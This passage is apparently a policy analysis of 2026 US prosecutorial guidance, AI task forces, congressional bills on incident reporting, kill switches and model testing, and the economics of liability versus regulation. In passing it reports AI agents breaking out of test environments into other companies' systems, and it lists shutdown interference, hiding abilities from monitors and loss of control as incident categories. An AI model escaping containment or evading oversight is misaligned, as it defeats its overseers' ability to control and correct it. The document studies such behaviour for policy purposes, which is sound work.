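The current administration has gone further on hacking cases. Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, told the attorney general to prioritise those involving AI. Executive Order 14434, of 29 September, told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", but it kept the existing legal definition of AI, so the new name gave prosecutors no new powers. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can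 reconstruct what their AI did*, notes that it includes many ordinary business tools as well as the most advanced models.

Attorney General Blanche created the Super Intelligence Task Force in a memo of 13 October, and the department announced it on 5 November. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward and Associate Deputy Attorney General Stephen Weiss lead it. According to *Government Renames AI, Launches Task Force* (2026), a summary of press coverage by the small technology site Dirty Static, the task force's members come from the FBI and from the divisions for criminal, civil, antitrust, national security and fraud cases. They are to coordinate AI cases, sort out overlapping investigations, recommend priorities and write guidance for prosecutors.

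The task force is also the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force, a separate White House body run by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force*. The Super Intelligence Force cannot bring cases. At its first meeting, on 15 October, it agreed to build ways for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards), and to set up a coordination group that includes the Justice Department. A developer that reports an incident this way may therefore be informing the department that could prosecute it, so it matters how prosecutors treat companies that come forward.

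### What prosecutors will ask

The guidance of 3 December is a nine-page memo from Blanche to the heads of all the department's components and to every US attorney, the officials who run its regional offices. It begins with limits that apply in any prosecution. Using AI does not change the elements of an offence, and unexpected behaviour by a system does not by itself make anyone guilty. Handing a task to AI does not protect a company if the responsible staff took part in a crime with the required mental state. For some offences, willful blindness meets that mental-state requirement.

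Weak controls do not prove guilt either. Prosecutors may conclude that a company supervised its AI badly without showing that anyone had the mental state most statutes require. The memo notes a few exceptions, such as the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires banks to run a programme against money laundering. A bank that willfully fails to maintain an adequate programme can be guilty even if prosecutors cannot identify a launderer it meant to help. No federal law imposes a similar duty on AI developers in general.

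Most of the memo concerns how prosecutors should judge a company's compliance programme, meaning its staff, rules and systems for preventing and detecting crime.

| Subject | What prosecutors will examine |
|---|---|
| The programme as a whole | Whether it is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice |
| Delegation to AI | What the company allowed the system to do, who was responsible for overseeing it, and whether the controls were a reasonable response to the risks |
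| Management | Whether leaders understand the risks, and how they learn of incidents and respond to them |
| Records | Whether there is a reliable account of what people instructed, decided and were warned about, and of what the system did |
| Readiness for an investigation | Whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company could preserve evidence |

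The question about delegation applies directly to the struggling hospital whose billing agent was told to obey the law. Under the guidance, neither an instruction to "follow the law" nor technical limits on what the agent can access show that a compliance programme is effective. The hospital would also have to explain who checked the bills and what would have alerted them to false codes.

The memo is most specific about records. It names "zero data retention", in which the company supplying a model does not store prompts or answers, with exceptions that vary by supplier. Many businesses choose this to protect confidential data. The memo does not forbid it, but says prosecutors should ask whether it was reasonable given the risks and whether the business kept other evidence. A law firm that uses a model to polish letters could easily justify the choice, but a chemical company would find that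 harder if it let an agent adjust the pressure in its reactors and kept no log of the adjustments.

Logs can hurt the company that keeps them, because they may show that a manager saw a warning and ignored it. In many cases, a company with no logs would be harder to convict than one with complete logs. The guidance counters this incentive by letting prosecutors count missing records against a company when they decide how to treat it. But this works only if prosecutors have enough other evidence to bring a credible case, so a company that expects its logs to be the only evidence still has a reason not to keep them. Some privacy laws also require companies to delete personal data, and prosecutors have yet to show how they will treat a company that deleted records for that reason.

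Smalley reported that prosecutors may credit a company's compliance programme if it gave AI appropriate attention and resources, even if it did not prevent the misconduct. Detecting a problem early enough to fix and report it can "strongly support" a finding that the programme worked. In the Department of Justice's announcement, Weiss encouraged companies to limit what AI agents are authorised to do, monitor their effects in real time and welcome independent testing.

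That is sensible advice, but testing also has risks. Several of the 2026 break-ins began in tests run by an outside company. A developer that wants credit for independent testing would do well to show prosecutors how it kept the test contained.

### How the guidance affects a charge

Guidance of this kind matters only when prosecutors already think they can prove a crime. The Justice Manual, the department's rulebook for its lawyers, lists about a dozen factors for deciding whether to charge a company. They include the seriousness of the offence, how widespread it was, whether the company cooperated, and the state of its compliance programme at the time of both the offence and the charging decision. The December memo adds to the part about compliance programmes.

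Suppose a mortgage lender's AI agent fills in applications for government-insured loans and starts inflating incomes so that more borrowers qualify. A branch supervisor discovers this and tells her staff to leave the agent alone, because the extra loans bring in revenue for the lender and a bonus for her. Both she and the lender could be guilty of making false statements to the government.

Now suppose that the lender's auditors compare a sample of applications with payslips every week. They find the problem after three weeks, stop the agent, preserve its logs and call the department. Prosecutors could reasonably charge the supervisor and either decline to charge the lender or offer it a non-prosecution agreement. If the lender had kept no logs and ignored two complaints from borrowers, prosecutors would have a much stronger reason to insist that it plead guilty.

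The programme can also reduce the fine after a conviction. Under the US Sentencing Commission's guidelines, which judges must consider but need not follow, a court starts with a base fine and multiplies it by a range that depends on a "culpability score". A company normally starts with five points. An effective compliance programme takes off three, and reporting the crime promptly, cooperating fully and accepting responsibility together take off another five.

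If the base fine in the lender's case was $100 million and nothing else changed the score, the recommended range would be:

- no credit (5 points): 1.0 to 2.0 times the base, or $100 million to $200 million
- credit for the programme (2 points): 0.4 to 0.8 times, or $40 million to $80 million
- credit for the programme and for reporting (below zero): 0.05 to 0.2 times, or $5 million to $20 million

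The best record would cut the recommended fine by at least 90%. A company usually loses the credit for its programme if senior managers took part in the offence or if the company unreasonably delayed reporting it.

None of this helps prosecutors if nobody noticed the inflated incomes, because the supervisor would not have knowingly made a false statement. With no criminal charge, the quality of the lender's programme would not matter. Another option, mentioned in a footnote to the guidance, is a civil suit under the False Claims Act, where recklessness is enough.

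So the guidance has the most effect when a company employs a guilty person, and much less when an AI disaster results from carelessness alone.

### The White House Accord

The guidance also draws on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the administration released on 29 September, the same day as the renaming order. The Accord sets out four layers of checks on AI, but it is voluntary and has no penalties for companies that fail to carry them out.

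The December memo calls the Accord informative and says companies should have rigorous internal controls to keep their technology working as planned and to find and fix problems quickly. A prosecutor could therefore treat the Accord as a rough description of what a careful AI company does. If a developer's employee committed fraud after the developer had abandoned a check it agreed to in the Accord, prosecutors could cite the abandoned check as a sign that the developer's compliance programme existed mainly on paper.

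The Accord adds very little where no crime has taken place. Breaking a commitment in it is not an offence and would rarely amount to fraud. A developer that declined to sign faces the same statutes as one that signed, but prosecutors might still ask why it lacked checks that its competitors had accepted. The Accord could therefore gradually influence what counts as reasonable throughout the industry. That would take years of cases, and the department has so far brought none that depended on the Accord.

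### Whom officials say they will pursue

Officials have mostly spoken about people who set out to misuse AI. At the task force's launch, Blanche promised to keep prosecuting "individuals whose use of SI violates the law", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US Justice Department sets up AI task force*. The department said its targets were foreign states, criminal gangs, and people or firms that use AI for fraud or other unlawful conduct. FBI Director Kash Patel has focused on models built for crime.

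Prosecutors would have a relatively good case against someone who trained a model to write malicious software and sold it to hackers. Like Backpage's managers, the seller would have designed the service for customers who were breaking the law, so it would be easier to prove that he wanted their crimes to succeed. A developer whose general-purpose agent escaped from a test does not resemble any of the targets officials have named. Unless someone had lied about the incident or destroyed evidence, the department would probably treat the case as a low priority, and it would usually have a weak case under existing law too.

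These statements are a weaker guide to what would happen after a catastrophe. Officials are describing the cases they see now, and "other unlawful conduct" could include almost anything. If an AI agent killed several hundred people, the public would demand an investigation whatever the task force's priorities were. Prosecutors could then search the developer's records for false statements, as they did with Boeing.

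A similar policy on cryptocurrency has already changed a prosecution. In April 2025, Blanche, then deputy attorney general, told prosecutors to stop using criminal cases to impose regulation on digital assets. The law firm Steptoe quotes his memo, *Ending Regulation by Prosecution*, as saying that the department "is not a digital assets regulator". The December memo uses similar wording when it says the department will not act as a general regulator of AI.

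A month later, prosecutors dropped their claim that Tornado Cash, the service co-founded by Roman Storm, had failed to register with the Treasury, even though a judge had refused to dismiss the indictment against its developers the previous autumn (Raymond and Akbari 2025, *DOJ Crypto Enforcement Is Shifting To Target Willfulness*). They kept the claim that the developers had knowingly moved criminal money, and Storm was convicted on it. If prosecutors read the AI memo in the same way, they would be reluctant to stretch a technical offence to cover an accident but willing to charge a developer that knew what its users were doing.

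### Staff and competing priorities

The department has not published the task force's budget or said how many people work for it. Its members represent existing divisions, so its capacity will depend largely on the staff and money those divisions can spare. A serious AI case would require investigators to reconstruct thousands of actions by an agent, understand how its developer tested it, and find experts who could explain both to a jury. The company would have its own lawyers and engineers working on its defense.

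Staff were already under strain early in 2026. On 2 February a senior official gave the 93 US attorney's offices four days to name one or two prosecutors each, or 93 to 186 in total, for "emergency jump teams", according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Orders Emergency Surge Prosecutors From All US Attorneys* (2026). The teams were to help districts handle alleged assaults on law enforcement officers or obstruction of their work. That same week, the media reported a new round of mass resignations by federal prosecutors in Minneapolis.

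This is only indirect evidence about AI cases, since the assignments were meant to be short. It shows the department can move lawyers quickly, which would help after an AI disaster. But a lawyer who has spent the year on obstruction cases will need time to learn how an AI agent works, and experienced prosecutors who have resigned are hard to replace.

In 2025 the department also closed the Consumer Protection Branch, one of the offices with the most relevant experience. The branch handled criminal and civil cases about unsafe food, drugs and medical devices, the main field in which an executive can be guilty without having known of the problem. Its criminal cases went to the Criminal Division, and most of its civil enforcement went to a new office in the Civil Division. A case about a faulty AI device often calls for an injunction as well as a criminal charge, so two divisions now have to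 coordinate work that one branch used to do. The statutes are unchanged, and many of the lawyers may have moved with the work.

For companies more generally, policy in 2025 moved towards fewer prosecutions. The department paused new foreign bribery investigations for several months, then resumed them under narrower rules. In May, the Criminal Division issued a policy that stressed prosecuting individual wrongdoers and the benefits of self-disclosure, according to the law firm Benesch. The dismissal of the Boeing charge in November fits this pattern.

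The department showed some signs of moving in the other direction in 2026. Its new Fraud Division has a Corporate Enforcement Section that will check whether companies are complying with their criminal settlements, and the division plans a whistleblower programme to attract substantial tips about business fraud (Appel (2026), *Whistleblower program coming to DOJ's fraud division, McDonald says in memo*). Tips from engineers could be very valuable in a case about falsified safety tests. The division's prosecutors are also to follow the department's wider policies on charging companies, according to MLex's *New US DOJ Fraud Division gets marching orders for corporate investigations*.

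The division has its own priorities for corporate fraud cases, however. An October memo lists factors on which prosecutors "must place great weight", including whether a case involves government programmes, threats to national security or immigration offences, according to Law360's *DOJ Outlines New Corporate Fraud Enforcement Priorities*. A developer that lied to the Pentagon about its model's safety would fit the list better than one that told the same lie to a chain of private hospitals, even if the lie to the hospitals put far more people at risk.

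Shumate (2025), in *Civil Division Enforcement Priorities*, separately directed lawyers in the Civil Division, which handles major False Claims Act cases, to use their powers to "advance the Administration's policy objectives", and made combating discriminatory practices the first priority. A False Claims Act case against a careless AI supplier would have to compete with this work for the division's lawyers.

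### The unit that sues states over their AI laws

In January 2026, before the department had a task force for AI crime, Pam Bondi, then attorney general, created the AI Litigation Task Force. According to the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), its "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the President's policy of keeping regulation light. The task force could argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that federal rules override it, or that it is unlawful for some other reason.

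The October memo moved this work into the new task force. The earlier unit's vice chair came from Woodward's office, and Woodward now leads the combined task force with Weiss. Dirty Static argues that the two mandates conflict, because the same office must police the misuse of AI and remove legal obstacles for the companies that build it.

The two jobs are compatible in principle. An official can believe that 50 sets of state rules would burden developers and also want to imprison a developer who commits fraud. The department also has not suggested that it would challenge ordinary state homicide laws, which the country would mostly have to rely on if an AI failure killed people on land.

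The arrangement can still weaken enforcement. If a state requires developers to report safety incidents, their reports give federal prosecutors a record of what each company knew and when. A successful challenge to that law would deprive prosecutors of this record. The task force's leaders would have to weigh this evidence against a presidential policy that treats such laws as a burden. Working closely with AI companies against the states could also make the office slower to suspect those companies of crimes. No public evidence shows that this has happened, but the task force had existed for less than two months when the guidance appeared.

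### Predictability and discretion

Woodward argues that the guidance gives companies "predictability" about how prosecutors will judge them, and so encourages them to adopt AI safely. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *DOJ Announces Revisions to Corporate Compliance Guidance* reproduces a speech on an earlier revision, in which an official made a similar argument. The official said that companies are "the first line of defense against corporate crime", so the department should explain how it evaluates their efforts.

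A company deploying an agent can now use the guidance's list of likely questions to prepare its answers, and its compliance staff can cite the list when asking for a bigger budget. The guidance also says that unexpected behaviour is not by itself a crime, which should reassure companies that might otherwise avoid reporting incidents.

The guidance does not specify how extensive a company's controls must be. "Reasonable" controls depend on the risk, and prosecutors will judge that risk after something has gone wrong, when the danger looks more obvious than it did before. To limit this hindsight bias, the memo states that misconduct does not prove a programme was ineffective. The memo also allows the task force to revise the guidance at any time.

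The memo's claim to create no new obligations follows an established policy. In February 2025 the Department of Justice's *Reinstating the Prohibition on Improper Guidance Documents* (2025) barred guidance that affects private parties' rights and duties without going through the formal process for making rules. The December memo therefore says that it does not require any particular technology, test or method of keeping records. This is legally correct, and a company that thinks prosecution unlikely can ignore the memo without legal penalty. But a company that fears prosecution may follow it anyway, much as it would follow a rule.

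Critics are more worried about which companies the department will investigate at all. On 4 December, the day after the memo appeared, the former federal prosecutor Andrew Weissmann wrote that the department was plainly not applying it to the chipmaker Nvidia. He noted that Blanche had called Nvidia a good corporate citizen, although the department had no known investigation of the company and Nvidia had never had a chief compliance officer. He suggested that the guidance had an unwritten exception for friends of the President.

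One day's silence is weak evidence that prosecutors are ignoring a memo, particularly as they do not usually announce investigations. The memo also covers only how to assess a company whose conduct they are already examining, and doesn't require them to inspect every AI company. But that limited scope supports Weissmann's broader complaint, because officials make the most important decision, whether to open a case, before the guidance applies, and the memo doesn't limit that choice.

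Notter writes in *DOJ Shifts Raise Ethics Questions For White Collar Defense* that recent changes in how the department handles clemency and dismisses charges have created ethical grey areas for lawyers defending people accused of business crimes. If companies come to believe that political access matters as much as a good compliance programme, they will have less reason to pay for one.

The Department of Justice's *General Policy Regarding Charging, Plea* (2025) tells prosecutors that a person's political associations, activities or beliefs must not influence a charging decision, but it also states that nobody can enforce the policy in court. A charged developer could argue that prosecutors had unconstitutionally singled it out, but it would need strong evidence that they had spared similar companies for an improper reason, and courts very rarely accept this argument. People harmed by a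 developer that the department chose not to charge would have even less recourse, because no court could order prosecutors to bring the case.

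## What the bills before Congress would add

The guidance tells prosecutors how to use existing statutes, but only Congress can create a new duty or offence. None of the main proposals on dangerous AI systems had become law by early December 2026. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

### Reporting incidents and opening models to testers

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wants to create an AI Safety Board. His Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 would require developers to give the government access to a new model 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours in some cases.

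Warner had introduced a different bill in July, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026). It would require developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. A developer that refused would owe at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available, or $36.5 million for a full year, which a large developer could treat as a business expense. Incident reporting is voluntary under the July bill but mandatory under the September bill.

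Google did not disclose its May break-ins until September. A 30-day reporting deadline would have required it to tell the government sooner, if the deadline covered tests and Google knew what had happened. A reporting duty does little unless developers must also monitor their tests. It would not have helped with Anthropic's April incident, for example, because the company had missed it.

Such a duty would also help prosecutors without creating a new crime. A concealment charge under § 1001 generally requires a duty to disclose, so with one in place, prosecutors could charge an executive who knowingly hid a reportable incident. Employees who conspired to deceive the board could be charged with conspiracy to defraud the United States, as Boeing was.

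On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, and Warner promised to keep pushing (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Cruz chairs the Commerce Committee, which handles much of the Senate's AI legislation. He favours lighter rules, and his SANDBOX Act of 2025 would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal regulations. One objection is little evidence of how a full vote would go, but it is enough to stop a bill that Senate leaders have not scheduled for debate.

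In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill that relies more on outside auditors. It would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), provides for licensed evaluators and defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage.

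### Who would press the switch

The AI Emergency Button Act, proposed by Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require every advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch. The developer would decide when to use it. Kennedy has said that a model able to improve itself might, in the worst case, escape human control.

Kennedy sought unanimous consent on 16 September, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul said Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the idea because it would cause further delay.

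Kennedy's bill addresses a technical problem more than a legal one. As he describes it, the bill would not help the department find a legal basis for a shutdown order, and a company with a working switch could still choose not to use it.

A separate House bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would let the government make that choice. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July. It would initially cover only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from models trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power. These thresholds address much of Paul's objection, since a clinic using prescription software would not have to build anything. The clinic could still lose the software if the model behind it went offline, so the bill would direct regulators to consider moving users to a backup system.

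The bill defines a "covered incident" to include:

- unintended conduct by a system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- a system hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, meaning broadly that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

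A company would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. After determining that an incident had occurred, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to cut off users or shut the system down. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, which could later become evidence in a prosecution. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but the request for reconsideration would not suspend the order.

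The government would not have to prove that anyone intended or foresaw the harm. Civil penalties would run up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the rules on emergency orders. The Secretary could also ask the attorney general to sue over a violation that had happened or was about to happen. This would give the Justice Department a legal basis it now lacks for seeking an injunction, but the bill creates no criminal offence.

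The bill would probably not have covered this year's break-ins, because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Regulators could argue that OpenAI's agents left the test when they entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI would reply that the agents were still trying to complete the test, and the text is unclear on this point. Congress could fix this by excluding only what happens inside the test environment.

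The bill would also do little about a careless customer. In the three-state blackout example, the developer, if large enough, would have to report the deaths and might receive a shutdown order. The utility would probably not be covered, because it used the agent without offering it to anyone else, and its head of operations would face no new charge for ignoring the test report.

### Stopping a release

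The House bill would allow a shutdown order only after an incident. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would apply earlier. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy for the most advanced AI systems. Nobody could deploy such a system without complying with the programme's requirements, and violators would be liable for at least $1 million a day, according to the bill's text.

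The penalty clause includes no mental-state requirement and does not specify whether the fine is civil or criminal. If a court treated it as criminal, the developer could cite the machine-gun case, *Staples*, to argue that prosecutors must prove it knew the relevant facts. Such knowledge would rarely be difficult to prove, since a company knows whether it has submitted a model for testing.

The bill went to the Commerce Committee in September 2025 (LegisLetter, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*). A year later, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

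Other senators were negotiating a draft that would let the government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By 29 September bipartisan talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

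Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published the draft on 16 October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the draft would not require evaluators to have a licence. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

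The botnet cases suggest that requiring a court's approval need not make the process slow. It would also protect developers from officials who wanted to punish a company for political reasons. The word "imminent" is a bigger problem. If tests showed that a model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, a judge could reasonably find the risk catastrophic but not imminent, because the harm might depend on someone deciding to try it months later.

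On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that led to Anthropic's two most powerful models going offline. Officials had concluded that the models' safeguards were too weak to prevent catastrophic cyberattacks. Lieu argues that the government had to improvise with a trade law that was never designed for AI emergencies and offered no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. The executive branch can therefore sometimes stop a model without a new statute, but in this case it used a Commerce Department power that prosecutors do not have.

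Kennedy's bill gives the decision to the developer, the House bill gives it to a cabinet secretary, and Anthropic's draft gives it to a judge. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Klaassen (2026) warn that it remains dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, would go much further. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026) in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

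### An offence of reckless deployment

Most of these proposals would punish a company for breaking a rule about testing, reporting or shutdown. They would not make it a crime to release a system while consciously disregarding the danger that it will kill people. On 30 September senators from both parties pushed for civil and criminal liability for AI developers. How much criminal liability would add to current law depends mainly on the mental state Congress required. A new offence that required intent or knowledge would miss many of the cases that current law misses.

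The GUARD Act, a bill about chatbots and children, offers Congress a possible model. One version, reproduced by Bill Sponsor, would punish anyone who designs, develops or makes available a chatbot "knowing or with reckless disregard for the fact" that it poses a risk of soliciting minors into sexual conduct. Prosecutors would not have to show that the chatbot had harmed a child. In May, the Senate Judiciary Committee sent the full Senate an amended bill, officially titled *To require artificial intelligence chatbots to implement age verification measures* (2026).

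If Congress used the same wording for systems that pose a risk of mass death, the head of safety who left weak filters in place before the railway station attack could be guilty because she kept the model available despite the risk. She could be guilty even if she didn't know which user would attack. The utility's head of operations might still escape liability, since she used the agent but did not design, develop or offer it. Congress would have to add "deploy" to the list to cover her.

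The main objection is that almost any capable model poses some risk of helping with a terrible crime, so a broad offence could expose every developer to prosecution. Limiting the offence to substantial and unjustified risks would help, but juries would still have to decide which risks a product's usefulness justifies. Developers could also test less to avoid discovering dangers, so the offence would work better alongside mandatory testing. The Constitution bars retroactive criminal laws, so no new offence could apply to the break-ins of 2026.

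There is a separate dispute over whether developers have sought an exemption from civil liability. A bill could create one without mentioning immunity. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued after his catheter burst during a heart procedure. Congress had barred states from adding certain requirements for medical devices, and the Supreme Court held that this also blocked his negligence claim because federal regulators had approved the catheter. A company could therefore truthfully say it had never asked for immunity even if it had supported a bill that blocked many victims' claims by restricting state laws.

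Anthropic's draft would override some state laws, and the company said that part was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten. An override clause that expressly preserved ordinary negligence suits and state criminal law would avoid much of the problem.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, so this year's break-ins would probably not qualify on that ground. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish safety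 plans, and they must report incidents within 72 hours. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The department does not appear to have challenged either law, although its task force is responsible for contesting state AI laws.

| Proposal | Gap it would close | What it would leave open | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner's September bill | No duty to report; no regulator to inform | Reckless deployment | Blocked in the Senate, 29 September |
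| Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act | None of the four directly; it requires a means of shutdown | Whether the government can order a shutdown | Blocked in the Senate, 16 September |
| House AI Kill Switch Act | No duty to report; no regulator to inform; no power to stop a system after an incident | Most tests, smaller companies and criminal liability | Introduced in July |
| FRONTIER Act | No regulator to inform | Reckless deployment | Introduced in July |
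| Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill | No power to stop a release | Recklessness by a developer that has complied | In committee since September 2025 |
| Senate negotiators' draft | No power to stop a release | Criminal liability, unless the duty of care carries it | Talks stalled by 29 September |
| Anthropic's draft | No power to stop a release, but only for imminent risks | Serious dangers that are not imminent | Under revision in October |
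| Sanders's bill | No regulator to inform; no power to stop a release, for superintelligence | Reckless use of less advanced systems | Announced in September |
| Senate liability push | No offence of reckless deployment, if recklessness is enough | Harm that nobody foresaw | Senators' call of 30 September |

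## Prosecution after the harm or oversight before it

Most of these bills would add advance oversight, meaning duties, tests or approvals that apply before harm happens. The department's present powers mostly allow after-the-fact enforcement, in which prosecutors or victims go to court once the harm is done. Economists have compared the two approaches for decades. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, argued that the choice depends mainly on four things:

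- whether companies or officials know more about the risk
- whether the company could pay for the harm
- whether the company might escape a lawsuit
- what each system costs to run

Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School had civil damages in mind. His reasoning also applies to fines, since they too threaten a company with a loss of money, but it does not apply to prison sentences.

### Applying Shavell's tests to AI developers

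Developers usually know more than officials about their own models, because they train them, hold the test results and see how customers use them. This favours liability, since a company that must pay for harm has a reason to act on what it knows, while a regulator that cannot tell which companies are riskier has to set one standard for all. Shavell (1983) showed in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that the best single standard suits a company of average risk, so safer companies spend too much on precautions and more dangerous ones spend too little.

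This advantage is smaller than it looks for AI, because developers often don't know what their models will do or have already done. Anthropic took about three months to discover its April break-in. Officials may also know things that developers don't, such as which hospital networks foreign hackers have been studying. Shavell extended his model to cover a danger that only the regulator understands. If companies underestimate the danger, they take too little care even under the threat of a lawsuit, and a stricter standard can correct the mistake.

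The ability to pay matters because a company cannot lose more than it has. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for accidents*, notes that a company unable to pay for all the harm it might cause takes too few precautions and does too much of the risky activity. The largest developers could pay for almost any ordinary accident, but not for the worst failures that people fear from AI.

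Companies can escape a lawsuit when nobody can trace the harm to them, or when the harm is spread so thinly that no victim sues. An AI agent that uses stolen credentials can be hard to trace, as Hugging Face found in July. A developer can also escape criminal liability if nobody at the company had the required mental state.

Inspectors have to be paid every year, whereas courts have work to do only after an accident, so liability seems cheaper to run. But lawsuits are expensive when they happen. Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs consume a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Supervision should be fairly cheap too, because few companies train the most advanced models. If AI failures were expected to cause $5 billion of harm a year, a regulator with a $200 million budget would need to reduce that harm by 4% to match its budget, not counting developers' compliance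 costs.

In 1984 Shavell concluded that liability is suited to everyday accidents, but that serious hazards to health and the environment call for direct regulation. A catastrophic AI failure is more like these hazards. Still, developers know more about their systems than regulators do, which is a good reason to avoid rigid technical rules.

### What a $2 billion precaution is worth to a developer

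Suppose an AI failure would cost $5 trillion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The developer is worth $500 billion. It could halve the chance of failure by spending $2 billion a year on containment and testing.

In Shavell's model, a company weighs the cost of a precaution against the reduction in what it expects to pay:

*expected payment = chance of the accident × chance of having to pay × the harm or the company's assets, whichever is smaller*

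| | Society | Developer that would certainly have to pay | Developer with a 50% chance of escaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if the failure happens | $5 trillion | $500 billion | $500 billion or nothing |
| Expected loss a year without the precaution | $5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Expected loss a year with it | $2.5 billion | $0.25 billion | $0.125 billion |
| Saving from the precaution | $2.5 billion | $0.25 billion | $0.125 billion |
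| Saving minus the $2 billion cost | +$0.5 billion | −$1.75 billion | −$1.875 billion |

The precaution is worth its cost to society, but a developer that cared only about money would not buy it. Even if the developer were certain to pay for the harm, it would need assets of $4 trillion for the precaution to pay for itself.

When some injurers escape liability, the usual remedy is to increase the damages the others pay. Shavell explains that if half escape, doubling the damages restores the incentive to take care. That works only if the company can pay the doubled amount. This developer goes bankrupt at $500 billion, so it makes no difference whether a court orders it to pay $5 trillion or $10 trillion.

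Real developers have other reasons to be careful, since their staff do not want to kill people and might be among the victims themselves. The calculation shows only how much the threat of having to pay adds to those reasons, which is very little when the harm is ten times the company's value.

In Shavell's model, the best policy is often to combine a fairly low compulsory standard with liability, which leads the riskier companies to do more than the standard requires. But if companies would pay for only a small part of the harm, liability adds nothing, and the regulator should set the standard as if there were no liability. For AI, this suggests relying on lawsuits for accidents that a developer could pay for and on advance rules for larger ones.

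### The case for relying on existing law

NetChoice, a technology trade association, argues that existing laws cover many harms from AI, including biased hiring, deceptive marketing and defamation. It says the government should enforce those laws and avoid "burdensome new regulations". Attorney General Blanche took a similar view when he said the department had no plans to regulate AI, as Tucker reported in September 2026.

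The best argument for this approach is that existing law applies to conduct, whatever technology people use. Fraud is a crime whether the lie concerns an AI agent or a used car. A statute written for AI has to define which systems it covers, and that definition may become outdated. If Congress regulated only models that cost more than $100 million to train, the law would not cover a cheaper model that turned out to be just as dangerous.

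Officials writing rules today would also have to guess what will go wrong. A rule written for the chatbots of 2023 would probably have focused on harmful answers and missed agents that leave one another messages and break out of a test environment. A poor rule can even make things worse if developers neglect real safety to pass an official test. A jury hears the case after the harm has happened, so it does not have to predict what will go wrong.

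This side's best answer to the $5 trillion example is prison. An executive cannot pass a prison sentence on to shareholders, and it is just as bad for her whether her company is worth $500 billion or nothing. Shavell himself lists criminal liability among the remedies for companies that cannot pay. Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* (2026) suggests that AI executives might adopt stronger safety measures if they faced prosecution whenever their systems carried out a cyberattack.

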